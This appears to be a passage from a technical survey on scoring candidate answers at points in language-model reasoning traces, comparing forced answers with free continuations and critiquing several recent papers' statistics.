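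The most critical of these studies is Cho, So and Lee (2025), *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*. They scored each option with and without the question and compared the two highest-ranked options. They called a decision choice-sensitive if the gap between those two options without the question was larger than the gap the question added. Between 50% and 60% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt contained only the question and they scored the full text of each option, which is the format closest to scoring open-ended answers. In formats that listed the options, 20% to 40% were. Dividing by the number of tokens didn't reduce the share of choice-sensitive decisions, and sometimes increased it.

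They then replaced one wrong option with irrelevant text. With options scored by the sum of their token log-probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose "Hello, everyone." in 93% of cases on HellaSwag. A longer greeting with a predictable continuation was chosen in 41% of cases on ARC-Challenge when the score was the mean log-probability per token.

To avoid this, Cho and colleagues propose the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). For a question Q, the listed choices C and an answer a, it is

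NPSQ(a) = [log P(a | Q, C) − log P(a | C)] / [−log P(a | C)]

The numerator is PMI with the question removed. The denominator is the numerator's largest possible value, so a score of 1 means that the question has made the answer certain. With NPSQ, the model chose either greeting in fewer than 0.2% of cases. This result is weaker than it seems, because NPSQ is zero by definition when the question has no effect, and the question has almost no effect on a greeting. In the formats that listed the options, the model still chose irrelevant texts in up to 11% of cases.

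The greeting also doesn't show that the sum is wrong, because the model may really be more likely to write "Hello, everyone." than one exact sentence chosen by a test designer. A candidate set made from the model's own answers contains no such strings, which removes most of the problem that NPSQ addresses.

Along a trace, NPSQ behaves like division by length, because each answer has its own denominator. If we use the neutral scores of −6.0 and −9.0 as log P(a | C), Darwin starts at 0.67 and Wallace at 0.69. A step that raises both answers' log-probabilities by 0.8 leaves the odds between them unchanged, but it puts Darwin ahead, at 0.80 to Wallace's 0.78.

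### Adding up the wordings or taking the best one

A direct way to deal with alternative wordings is to score several of them. Merging equivalent answers, as described earlier, already puts the wordings from the rollouts into groups. The researcher can then add up the probabilities in each group:

P(answer | x) = Σ P(w | x), summed over its wordings w after the context x

The table does this for the two authors.

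| Answer | Wording | Tokens | Probability | Token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | "Darwin" | 1 | 0.135 | −2.00 |
| Darwin | "Charles Darwin" | 2 | 0.025 | −1.84 |
| Wallace | "Alfred Russel Wallace" | 4 | 0.061 | −0.70 |
| Wallace | "Wallace" | 1 | 0.110 | −2.21 |
| Wallace | "Alfred Wallace" | 2 | 0.017 | −2.04 |

The probabilities add up to 0.160 for Darwin and 0.188 for Wallace, so Wallace leads with a normalised score of 0.54. Using only the most likely wording of each answer gives Darwin 0.135 and Wallace 0.110, which lowers Wallace's normalised score to 0.45. His score with the original pair of strings was 0.31. Only the 0.54 estimates how often the model would name Wallace among the answers that name either man.

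As with separate candidates, each wording needs an end marker and must be listed only once. *JET* (2026), which normalises summed scores over a list of candidates, notes that wording, token length and duplicate candidates affect its results. The total is also only a lower bound on the answer's probability. It will be too low for whichever answer has more wordings missing, so the researcher should search equally hard for wordings of every candidate, and forced answers are a good place to find them.

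Using only the most likely wording is simpler than summing the probabilities of all m wordings, and it underestimates the log of the total by at most log m, because the sum is at most m times its largest term. For three wordings, this limit is 1.10 nats. If each wording's share of an answer's probability stays the same throughout a trace, the error is constant and cancels from changes in the log-odds.

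The shares often change, because reasoning can settle the wording as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives "1.6" and "8/5" a probability of 0.30 each, then writes the result as a fraction in its next sentence of reasoning. The probabilities become 0.02 and 0.58. Their sum is still 0.60, because the model is no more likely to give this answer than before. But the probability of the most likely wording almost doubles, from 0.30 to 0.58, and a researcher who scores only "1.6" would see the answer's score fall from 0.30 to 0.02.

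*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* combines the best wording with the token mean. It scores the reference answer after each reasoning step as

score = max over wordings w of [log P(w | x) / number of tokens in w]

The main experiments use one standard wording of the answer to each problem. In a separate study, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote up to five equivalent short forms of the answer to each of 7,500 math training problems. Training with the best form raised accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also measures the trained model's accuracy, not how closely the score matches what a model would answer.

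Combining the two rules can select an unlikely wording. In the table, "Alfred Russel Wallace" has the best token mean of the wordings for Wallace, although the model is almost twice as likely to write "Wallace". For Darwin, the best token mean is for "Charles Darwin", which is one-fifth as likely as "Darwin". If the selected wording changes partway through a trace, the number of tokens in the denominator also changes, and the curve is no longer a rescaled version of the answer's log-probability.

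Dividing by answer length has almost no effect on the training method in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* when the answer has one fixed wording. The reward adds up increases in the score, and the program then standardises the rewards of all completions of the same problem, which cancels any constant divisor. Token means suit this training method, but that doesn't justify using them to compare different answers.

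The sum of length-normalised scores across wordings has no useful meaning. For Wallace, the exponentials of the three mean token log-probabilities are 0.50, 0.11 and 0.13. These add up to 0.74, but the combined probability of the listed wordings is 0.188.

### Which score to use

| Purpose | Recommended score |
|---|---|
| Estimating how often the model would give an answer now | Sum of token log-probabilities, with probabilities added over wordings and shown beside the covered mass |
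| Finding when support moves from one answer to another | The same score, compared through the log-odds |
| Measuring how far the context has raised an answer above its usual level | PMI, with one neutral context for the whole trace |
| Averaging the curves of one answer per question over many questions | Mean per token, or per byte if the models have different tokenizers |
| Ranking long options on a benchmark with an answer key | Character mean or PMI, chosen on separate questions |

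The averages in the fourth row need a length correction because long answers have more negative log-probabilities and would otherwise dominate them. For the first two purposes, which are the main ones in a trace study, the researcher should not correct for length, because the model does write a long answer's exact string less often. If an answer scores low because its probability is split among several wordings, adding those wordings to the group corrects the score without changing what it means.

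Some answers are too long for listing alternative wordings to work. A one-sentence explanation can be worded in so many ways that a list will cover only a tiny part of its probability. The researcher can instead ask the model for a shorter answer, such as a name or a number, or sample forced answers and group them by meaning.

A study that uses a length correction can repeat its analysis with the sum without running the model again. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used the sum in its main analysis, because the sum measures the probability of the complete response, and token means in a second analysis. With token means, the average correlation between a personality questionnaire and the paper's other measure of the models fell from 0.26 to 0.17, but the main finding, that the two measures disagree, remained. A trace study can similarly check whether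 the same answer gains support at the same sentence with the sum and with the length correction. If it doesn't, the lengths of the candidates are the likely cause, and the study should report the change in the summed score.

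## Comparing the scores with sampled answers

If the answer 12 has a probability of 0.60, about 60 of 100 sampled answers should be 12. Sampling can therefore check answer scores directly, but only when the samples and scores come from the same distribution. When the answer is a single token, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may closely approximate how often each answer appears over many identical queries. With longer answers and a chain of thought, the scores and sampled frequencies can differ widely even when the program has no errors.

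### Different targets

Suppose that a weaker model than the one in the earlier tables is working on the baker question and has just written "Three trays of four rolls are 12 rolls." The answer 12 now has a probability of 0.80, so four out of five forced answers would be 12. If the model continues reasoning instead, it adds the six later rolls in 75% of runs and ends on 18. In the other 25% it leaves them out and ends on 12. The two probabilities of 12 are then:

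- immediate: 0.80
- eventual: 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

Both are correct. Drawing more free continuations would bring the sampled frequency closer to 0.25, not to 0.80.

A forced answer can also be correct even though the model later abandons it. Zhou and colleagues took 24 prefixes at which the forced answer was correct and sampled eight free continuations from each. Twelve prefixes came from chains that ended on the correct answer, and 94 of their 96 continuations were correct. The other twelve came from chains that later abandoned it, and only 48 of their 96 continuations were correct. The gap is 50 points, with a 95% interval from 28 to 72. Part of this gap may come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. If the correct answer is one token with a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding would produce it every time, although almost half of sampled forced answers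 would be wrong.

A single study can mix the two targets. Boppana and colleagues force an answer from one model by taking its most likely letter, but they have a second model read the reasoning so far and predict which answer the first would reach if it continued. When the two answers disagree, the second model may have misread the text, or it may have correctly predicted a change of answer.

### The effect of the answer prompt

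An answer prompt both stops the reasoning and asks for the answer in a particular form. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering a model's reasoning, includes an experiment that helps separate these effects. On 387 questions, the model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. The agreed answer was correct 39.5% of the time. When the reasoning was closed at the same point and the model wrote its own reply, the reply was correct 49.4% of the time. Stopping lowered accuracy by 13.7 points with the first method but only 3.9 with the second.

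About 10 of the 13.7 points thus depended on how the model gave its answer, not on how long it had reasoned beforehand. But the reply may include further reasoning, so the wording of the prompt may not account for all 10.

### Answers and wordings outside the set

A normalised score corresponds to an answer's share of the samples that match one of the candidates, but sampled frequencies are often calculated over all samples.

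Comparing unnormalised probabilities with frequencies among all samples is usually better, because it accounts for answers outside the candidate set. Both the scores and the samples then need an "other" category. For the scores, this is 1 minus the candidates' total probability. For the samples, it is the share of answers that match no candidate, including unreadable ones.

Equivalent wordings of an answer cause a similar mismatch, because a parser counts them together while a score covers only one. The researcher should therefore compare the answer's frequency among the samples with the summed likelihood of its wordings.

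### Temperature and token filters

As *JET* specifies for its own candidate scores, teacher forcing normally uses the model's full vocabulary with no temperature adjustment or filtering. Sampling programs often use both. At a temperature of 0.6, a split of 0.70 to 0.30 between two one-token answers becomes:

0.70^(1/0.6) / [0.70^(1/0.6) + 0.30^(1/0.6)] = 0.552 / (0.552 + 0.134) = 0.80

The other answer falls to 0.20, so the sampled frequencies will differ from the scores by 0.10 however many samples the researcher draws. With the same scores, greedy decoding would give frequencies of 1 and 0.

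Sampling filters can exclude some answers completely. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen, which has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens but recommended settings that sample from only the 20 most likely. An answer that begins with the 21st most likely token has a positive score but can never appear in those samples.

Sampling forced answers at temperature 1 with no filters, as recommended earlier, avoids both problems. If the samples already exist, the program can instead apply their temperature and filters to the token probabilities when scoring. It has to do this at every token, because adjusting the probabilities of complete answers can give a different result.

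No such correction exists for free continuations, because the settings affect every token of the remaining reasoning as well as the answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that raising the temperature generally spread the eventual-answer distribution over more answers. A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves at its usual settings should therefore sample continuations at those settings and report that the scores use different settings.

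### Estimating the eventual-answer distribution

To estimate how often a model would eventually give answer a, the researcher draws N free continuations from the prefix and counts:

Ê(a) = (number of continuations that end on a) / N

If the true probability is p and the continuations are independent, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use 16 continuations, which gives a standard error of 0.125 at p = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the probability at which an answer has a 5% chance of not appearing in any continuation.

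| Continuations | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Missed 5% of the time at p = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.106 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

Sixteen continuations are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.9 from 0.3, but not 0.5 from 0.4. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 throughout a trace, the estimated leader will change repeatedly by chance. These errors affect any measure of movement computed from the counts.

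Averages over many traces are more reliable. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) also used 16 continuations to study whether a model's uncertainty falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. They measured this with a correlation along each trace, and repeated the analysis on 100 questions with 32 continuations and more closely spaced cuts. The average correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.83 for one model and fell from 0.80 to 0.71 for another. It remained strongly positive for both, which supports the general finding but gives little evidence of how accurate any single curve is. They also point out that their estimate of entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is biased in small samples. It tends to be too low, partly because rare answers don't appear.

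*Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) generates one completion from each of many points in a reasoning trace and takes the most common answer overall. This raised accuracy by up to 13% on a set of competition problems. But it doesn't estimate the distribution of answers at each point, because one completion per point is too few and pooling them mixes answers from different stages of the reasoning.

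The eventual answer can remain uncertain until late in the trace, so sampling only at early prefixes isn't enough. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cut traces after three quarters of their length and regenerated the rest once. For GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science problems, the new ending reached the original answer 66% of the time if that answer was correct and 22% if it was wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the figures were 96% and 62%. These averages include only problems on which the model gave both correct and incorrect answers, so they overstate the uncertainty on a typical problem.

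### *The Detection-Extraction Gap*

Wang and Zhu compared free continuations with forced answers at the same prefixes. They tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with and without thinking, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. Their main benchmark was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They also used 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 164 programming problems.

For each problem, they cut a full rollout at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. At each cut, they sampled eight free continuations and recorded the share that were correct. They also forced an answer at each cut by appending "Therefore, the final answer is \boxed{" and decoding greedily. For the thinking models and GPT-OSS-120B, they called a problem recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were correct. For the Qwen3 models without thinking, the threshold was seven.

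With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable at the 10% prefix, but only 34% of forced answers were correct. The next table shows the results at this prefix for all five configurations. It lists 75% rather than 70% for the same model, apparently because it reports the average success rate of the continuations instead of the share of problems that reached the threshold.

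| Model | MATH-500, continued | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, continued | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

Free continuations did much better than forced answers in every case, and changing the suffix didn't remove the gap. According to the paper's abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the recoverable cases, but according to the body, it fails on most of them. The body is right, because forcing gave a wrong answer on 208 of the roughly 350 recoverable problems, or about 59%. The 42% figure is the share of all 500 problems.

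The gap narrowed as the model completed more of its reasoning. The following table gives its size on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |

For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the accuracy gap between continuations and forced answers at the 70% prefix is below 5 points in the paper's text but at least 5 in its table. The 54-point gap at the start also doesn't match the headline figures of 70 and 34, which differ by 36 points, so it must come from a different average of the continuations or a different group of problems. A finer test on 50 problems found gaps of 54 to 62 points up to the 10% prefix, but forced answers were 2.9 points more accurate than continuations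 at the halfway point.

Better forced answers explain most of this narrowing, but continuations also became less accurate late in the trace. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the paper reports that their agreement with the correct answer fell from 81% at the 50% prefix to 68% at the 90% prefix. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning can disturb an answer the model had already reached. They also mention limiting continuations to twice the length of the remaining reasoning. If that limit applied here, it would have allowed only very short continuations near the end and could have cut off some runs before they gave an answer.

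### What the two case studies show

Wang and Zhu illustrate the gap with the two problems introduced earlier. On the alternating sum, the forced answer was still 50 instead of −50 after 80% of the reasoning, so stopping very early wasn't the only cause of the error.

Greedy decoding doesn't show how close the model came to giving the correct answer. The model's first choice was between the digit 5 and a minus sign, and it would write 5 whether the probability of 5 was 0.51 or 0.99. Scoring "50" and "−50" would distinguish these cases.

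The second problem applies f(x) = 2ˣ four times, which gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and asks for the square root of the last value. All eight continuations reached the correct answer, 256. The forced answer was 4, an intermediate value. The paper describes it as f(1), the result of the first step, but it is the result of the second. Here the difference between answering now and continuing is enough to explain why the forced answer didn't match the sampled ones, because the model had more steps to work through before it could answer.

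The same explanation weakens the paper's claim that models have the answer before they can output it. On a sample of 100 mathematics problems, continuations from the 10% prefix averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 tokens left in the original chains, so the model had room to solve the whole problem from the start. A majority vote over eight runs from the question alone was correct on 87.6% of solvable problems, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% prefix. The continuations' high success rate therefore shows that the model usually solves these problems, not that it had already solved them a tenth of the way through its reasoning.

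A diagnostic mentioned earlier, the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, is closer to answer scoring. Wang and Zhu define it as:

(1/m) × Σ log P(zᵢ | q, r₁…rₖ, z₁…zᵢ₋₁), summed over the m answer tokens

The formula has no answer prompt, so it measures how likely the model is to write the answer as the next words of its reasoning. That probability can be tiny even when the model would certainly give the answer if asked. The paper reports no results for this diagnostic, so it doesn't test whether the correct answer's likelihood tracks how often that answer appears in samples.

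### What the total-variation bound covers

Wang and Zhu explain the gap with an inequality. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the answer is correct. If a* is the correct answer, it follows that

P(a* after continuing) − P(a* after forcing) ≤ total variation distance

The inequality holds for probabilities over the same set of outcomes. The experiment generated forced answers greedily and sometimes counted problems above a threshold, so it did not measure those probabilities.

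Suppose that continuing and forcing both give the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and one wrong answer 0.55, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. If answers are one token long, greedy decoding would always give the wrong answer, while sampling would give the correct one 45% of the time. The measured gap would be 45 points, which exceeds the supposed bound of zero. Treating the greedy output as its own distribution would restore the inequality, but the distance would then include the effect of greedy decoding as well as that of the suffix.

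The threshold can also put the share of recoverable problems well below or above the average probability that belongs in the inequality. If each continuation has a 60% chance of being correct on every problem, only 32% of problems will have at least six correct continuations out of eight. If the chance is 90%, 96% of problems will.

Even with exact probabilities, a large distance wouldn't show that the suffix caused it, because forcing an answer also removes the remaining reasoning, which by itself changes the answer distribution. Wang and Zhu treat the narrowing gap as confirmation that the suffix becomes more natural near the end, but having fewer reasoning steps left to remove would also narrow the gap.

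The paper makes a further error about the precision of eight continuations. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its true value. For an error of at least ε, the bound on the probability is

2 × exp(−2Nε²)

With N = 8 and ε = 0.25, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of 0.25 or more to 2 × exp(−1), or about 0.74. It therefore guarantees an estimate within 0.25 of the true value only 26% of the time, not 91% as the paper states. A 91% guarantee would take 25 continuations. The estimates are actually much more reliable than the guarantee. A direct binomial calculation, counting errors of exactly 0.25 as within the limit, gives 93% when p is exactly 0.5 and about 82% for the least favourable values of p.

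The same mistake affects the paper's guarantee for its early-stopping method. In the paper's analysis, the method stops reasoning when at least six of eight continuations give the correct answer. A model that solves a problem only half the time will pass this test by chance in about 14% of attempts.

### Scoring the end of each continuation

A hybrid of sampling and scoring can estimate the eventual-answer distribution more precisely. The researcher samples the remaining reasoning as before but, instead of recording one answer at the end of each run, scores every candidate there. The average of these probabilities is the estimate:

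Ĥ(a) = (1/N) × Σ P(a | q, r₁…rₖ, cᵢ), summed over continuations c₁ to c_N

This follows from the definition of the eventual-answer distribution, which averages the answer probabilities over all possible continuations. Scoring still uses sampled reasoning, but it removes the randomness of drawing the final answer.

The table shows four invented continuations of the baker question. The reasoning in the fourth ends without establishing whether the later rolls count.

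| Continuation | Probability of 12 | Probability of 18 | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the six rolls | 0.02 | 0.97 | 18 |
| Adds the six rolls | 0.01 | 0.98 | 18 |
| Leaves them out | 0.90 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Ends undecided | 0.40 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Estimate from scores | 0.33 | 0.65 | |
| Estimate from counts | 0.25 | 0.75 | |

For the same number of continuations, the hybrid never has more variance than counting. Let P be the probability of answer a at the end of a random continuation. Then

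variance of the count estimate = [variance of P + average of P(1 − P)] / N

variance of the hybrid estimate = [variance of P] / N

The average of P(1 − P) can't be negative, so removing it can only reduce the variance or leave it unchanged.

The hybrid improves more on counting when the model is more undecided at the end of its reasoning. With 16 continuations and an overall probability of 0.5, counting has a standard error of 0.125. If half the continuations end with a probability of 0.99 for the answer and half with 0.01, the hybrid lowers the standard error only to 0.122. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the error falls to 0.10. With 0.60 and 0.40, it falls to 0.025, which counting would need 400 continuations to match. Mathematics traces that end on a clear result will therefore gain little, while forecasts and questions of judgement may gain much more.

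If the researcher adds an answer prompt as soon as the reasoning ends, the prompt may again affect the scores. It is safer to let the model write its reply, cut the reply just before the answer, for example after the first `\boxed{`, and score the candidates there, so that the wording before the answer is the model's own. The rule for choosing the cut must depend only on the text before it. Cutting before the last mention of the final answer doesn't meet this condition, because the program can't find that point without knowing which answer the model gave.

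The researcher should average the unnormalised probabilities and normalise only afterwards, if at all. Normalising each continuation first would give one with a covered mass of 0.05 as much weight as one with 0.95. Runs that reach the token limit without an answer belong in the "other" category. The variance comparison assumes that sampling and scoring use the same temperature and filters for the answer tokens.

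### The closest studies to a direct test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to collect candidate answers from rollouts, score them at intermediate points in the reasoning, and compare the scores with how often each one is sampled from those points. Existing comparisons mostly use accuracy or the single most likely answer.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* comes closest to this comparison. It reads a distribution over candidate answers from one run of the network with an empty thinking block. The answer forced this way differed from the most common answer after free reasoning on a third of the test questions, and on 44% of those from the first quarter of 2026. When the paper kept the answer position fixed and varied only the reasoning before it, reasoning made the leading candidate more likely on about two thirds of the questions.

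On the main test questions, free reasoning was only 1.9 points more accurate than forced answering, even though the answers often differed. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two methods measure the same distribution. The study doesn't report how closely each candidate's probability matched its frequency among sampled answers. It also compares only answers given without reasoning and answers given after all the reasoning, with no points in between.

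### A validation protocol

Published results don't settle how well the scores match sampled answers, so a study of reasoning traces should check this on a subset of its own data. It should sample answers by making the model answer immediately after a step, to test whether the scores correctly describe the distribution of immediate answers. It should also sample answers after letting the model continue reasoning freely, to see how far the immediate-answer distribution is from the eventual one.

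1. Choose about 30 traces of different questions at random. Select six prefixes from each: the question alone, the ends of the sentences nearest to 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning, and the complete reasoning.
2. At every prefix, sample 200 forced answers with the study's main answer prompt, at temperature 1 and with no filters.
3. From the same prefixes, sample 16 free continuations at the same settings. Start from the original tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did, instead of converting the reasoning to text and back.
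4. Assign the sampled answers to the candidate groups, keeping an "other" category, and compare their frequencies with the unnormalised scores.
5. Repeat the comparison with free continuations using the hybrid estimate.

Two hundred forced answers give a standard error of at most 0.035 and take little computation at ten tokens each. The continuations take far more, about 4.3 million tokens in step 3 if they average 1,500 tokens each. Sixteen continuations per prefix are enough for an average over 30 traces, because the sampling errors largely cancel. A trace that the study discusses individually needs at least 64 continuations at each prefix discussed.

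The researcher can also sample answers from the prefixes just before and after the largest change in the scores, since the study's conclusions may depend on them. These results should stay separate from the averages, because prefixes chosen for an extreme change don't represent the rest of the trace.

Total variation distance is a convenient measure of disagreement. For scores p and sampled frequencies f, it is

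½ × Σ |p(a) − f(a)|, summed over the candidates and "other"

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) compares distributions of model responses using total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Total variation is easier to interpret here because a distance of 0.03 means that the probabilities from scoring and sampling differ by at most 3 percentage points for any answer or group of answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, can become infinite when an answer with a positive score never appears in the samples.

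The table applies the comparison to the original baker trace after its first sentence, with invented sample counts.

| Source | 12 | 18 | 13 | Other | Distance from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer scores | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | |
| 200 forced answers | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.035 | 0.205 | 0.025 |
| 64 free continuations | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

Even if the two distributions were identical, sampling error would make the average distance for these scores about 0.04 with 200 samples, 0.07 with 64 and 0.15 with 16. The observed distance of 0.025 for forced answers is consistent with perfect agreement, but the distance of 0.79 for free continuations is far too large for sampling error to explain.

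The program can find the expected range for other scores by drawing the same number of answers from the scores, computing the distance, and repeating this several thousand times. A real distance above 95% of the simulated ones needs an explanation, although with 180 prefixes, about nine will exceed that limit by chance. For two sampled distributions, such as forced answers under two prompts, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the distance with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed answers.

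The pattern of disagreement helps to identify its cause.

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An answer is more frequent among forced answers than its score, and its samples have several wordings | Missing wordings |
| The leading answer is too frequent among forced answers, and unlikely answers are too rare | Temperature below 1 or an active filter |
| Scores and forced answers differ with neither pattern | An error in the tokens, end markers or parser |
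| Scores match forced answers but differ from free continuations after the complete reasoning | The answer prompt |
| Scores match forced answers but differ from free continuations only at earlier prefixes | The remaining reasoning, the answer prompt or both |

After any of the first three findings, the researcher should make a correction before interpreting any curves. The researcher should also add any frequent forced answer that matches no candidate to the candidate set, even though the distance may be small because the scores also assign that answer's probability to "other".

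If the scores differ from the sampled answers only at earlier prefixes, the study can still use them to report which answer the model would give if interrupted, but it can't present the curves as forecasts of the model's final answer.

To investigate the cause of an early difference, the researcher can close the thinking block at the same prefix and let the model write its reply without further prompting, as in the *VERS* experiment. If these replies match the forced answers, the wording after the closing marker probably has little effect. If they are closer to the free continuations, the researcher should check whether they contain new reasoning. A reply that works through the six extra rolls before giving 18 is effectively another continuation. If the reply gives 18 immediately, that suggests the wording of the answer prompt caused the difference.

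## Turning the scores into measures of belief change

Scoring six candidate answers after each sentence of a 100-sentence trace produces about 600 scores. Researchers have to reduce these to a few numbers to compare traces or find the sentences that changed the answer. Each measure leaves out some information, and two measures can give opposite impressions of the same trace.

This section uses another invented solution to the baker question, in which the model reconsiders its answer. The solution begins with the same sentence as the original trace. The columns for 12, 18 and 13 contain normalised scores.

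| Prefix | Latest sentence of reasoning | 12 | 18 | 13 | Covered mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, question only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | "Three trays of four rolls are 12 rolls." | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 | "Six more make 18." | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | "But the six may belong to another order." | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | "The question asks for every roll, so 18." | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

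The next table gives the main measures for this trace.

| Prefix | Log-odds of 18 against 12 | Margin of 18 | Entropy | Total variation from previous prefix | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.41 | 0.94 | | 12 |
| 1 | −1.32 | −1.39 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 4 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 18 |

### Log-odds and margin

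The log-odds of answer a against answer b are ℓₖ(a) − ℓₖ(b), which is zero when the two are equally likely. An increase of one nat, the unit of natural logarithms, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The first sentence lowers the log-odds of 18 against 12 by 1.10, which divides the odds by about three.

Log-odds ignore every other candidate. Suppose a sentence changed the normalised scores from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The answer 18 would catch up with 12, but 13 would overtake both. The margin avoids this problem by comparing one answer with all the others together:

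Mₖ(a) = ℓₖ(a) − log Σ exp ℓₖ(b), summed over every candidate b except a

The margin of an answer a equals log[qₖ(a) / (1 − qₖ(a))], where qₖ(a) is its normalised score. In the three-way example, the log-odds of 18 against 12 rise from −0.22 to 0, while the margin of 18 falls from −0.41 to −0.85. Li and colleagues apply this measure to the correct answer and call it the belief margin.

Both measures magnify changes close to 0 and 1. An answer whose normalised score rises from 0.0001 to 0.015 gains 5 nats of margin, although the model would still almost never give it. In the baker trace, the answer 18 gains only 2.5 nats when it rises from 0.20 to 0.75 and becomes the highest-scoring answer. A plot of margins therefore needs a plot of probabilities beside it.

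### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers:

Hₖ = −Σ qₖ(a) × log qₖ(a), summed over the candidate set

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and log 3, or 1.10, when three answers are equally likely. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call its exponential the effective support and interpret it as the effective number of plausible answers. In the baker trace, this number is 2.6 at the start, 2.0 after the first and second sentences, 2.4 after the third and 1.1 at the end.

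Entropy doesn't depend on which answer holds the probability. The second sentence raises the probability of 18 from 0.20 to 0.75 and lowers that of 12 from 0.75 to 0.20. This is the largest change in the trace, but it leaves the entropy the same, so a plot of entropy alone wouldn't show that the model's answer changed.

### Movement, changes of leader and commitment

Total variation, used earlier to compare scores with samples, also measures how far the distribution moves from one prefix to the next:

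Jₖ = ½ × Σ |qₖ₊₁(a) − qₖ(a)|

For the second sentence this is ½ × (0.55 + 0.55 + 0), or 0.55. The path length is the sum of all the movements, which is 1.63 for the baker trace. The direct distance between the first and last distributions is 0.58. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure directness by dividing the direct distance by the path length. Here that gives 0.36, which means that much of the movement cancelled out.

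They also measure whether the movement is gradual or sudden, with

(Σ Jₖ)² / (K × Σ Jₖ²)

where K is the number of steps. The value is 1 if every step moves the distribution equally far and 1/K if one step does all the moving. The baker trace scores 0.90, because all four sentences move the distribution substantially.

Normalised scores leave out changes in the covered mass, which rises from 0.60 to 0.80 between prefixes 0 and 1. If we instead use the unnormalised probabilities and add a fourth category for all other strings, the total variation is 0.30 rather than 0.25. This is still a lower bound, because probability can also move between answers within the fourth category.

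The leading answer changes three times, from 12 to 18, back to 12 and then to 18 again. Two of these changes return to an earlier leader. These counts do not distinguish a lead of 0.50 to 0.45 from a lead of 0.98 to 0.01, so the researcher should report the size of the lead before and after each change.

The point of commitment is the earliest prefix from which one answer stays at or above a threshold until the end. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8, which the baker trace reaches only at prefix 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 leaves the point of commitment at prefix 4. The answer 12 passes 0.7 at prefix 1 and 18 passes it at prefix 2, but neither stays there. The measure requires the complete trace, because a program that stopped the reasoning as soon as any answer passed 0.7 would return 12.

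Path length, directness and changes of leader all depend on the number of cuts. If the researcher scored only prefixes 0, 2 and 4, the path length would fall from 1.63 to 0.58, the directness would rise to its maximum of 1.00, and the leader would change once. Dividing the path length by the number of steps doesn't correct this, since the average would still fall from 0.41 to 0.29. To compare traces, a researcher needs to cut them by the same rule, and preferably at similar intervals.

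### Results from sixteen models

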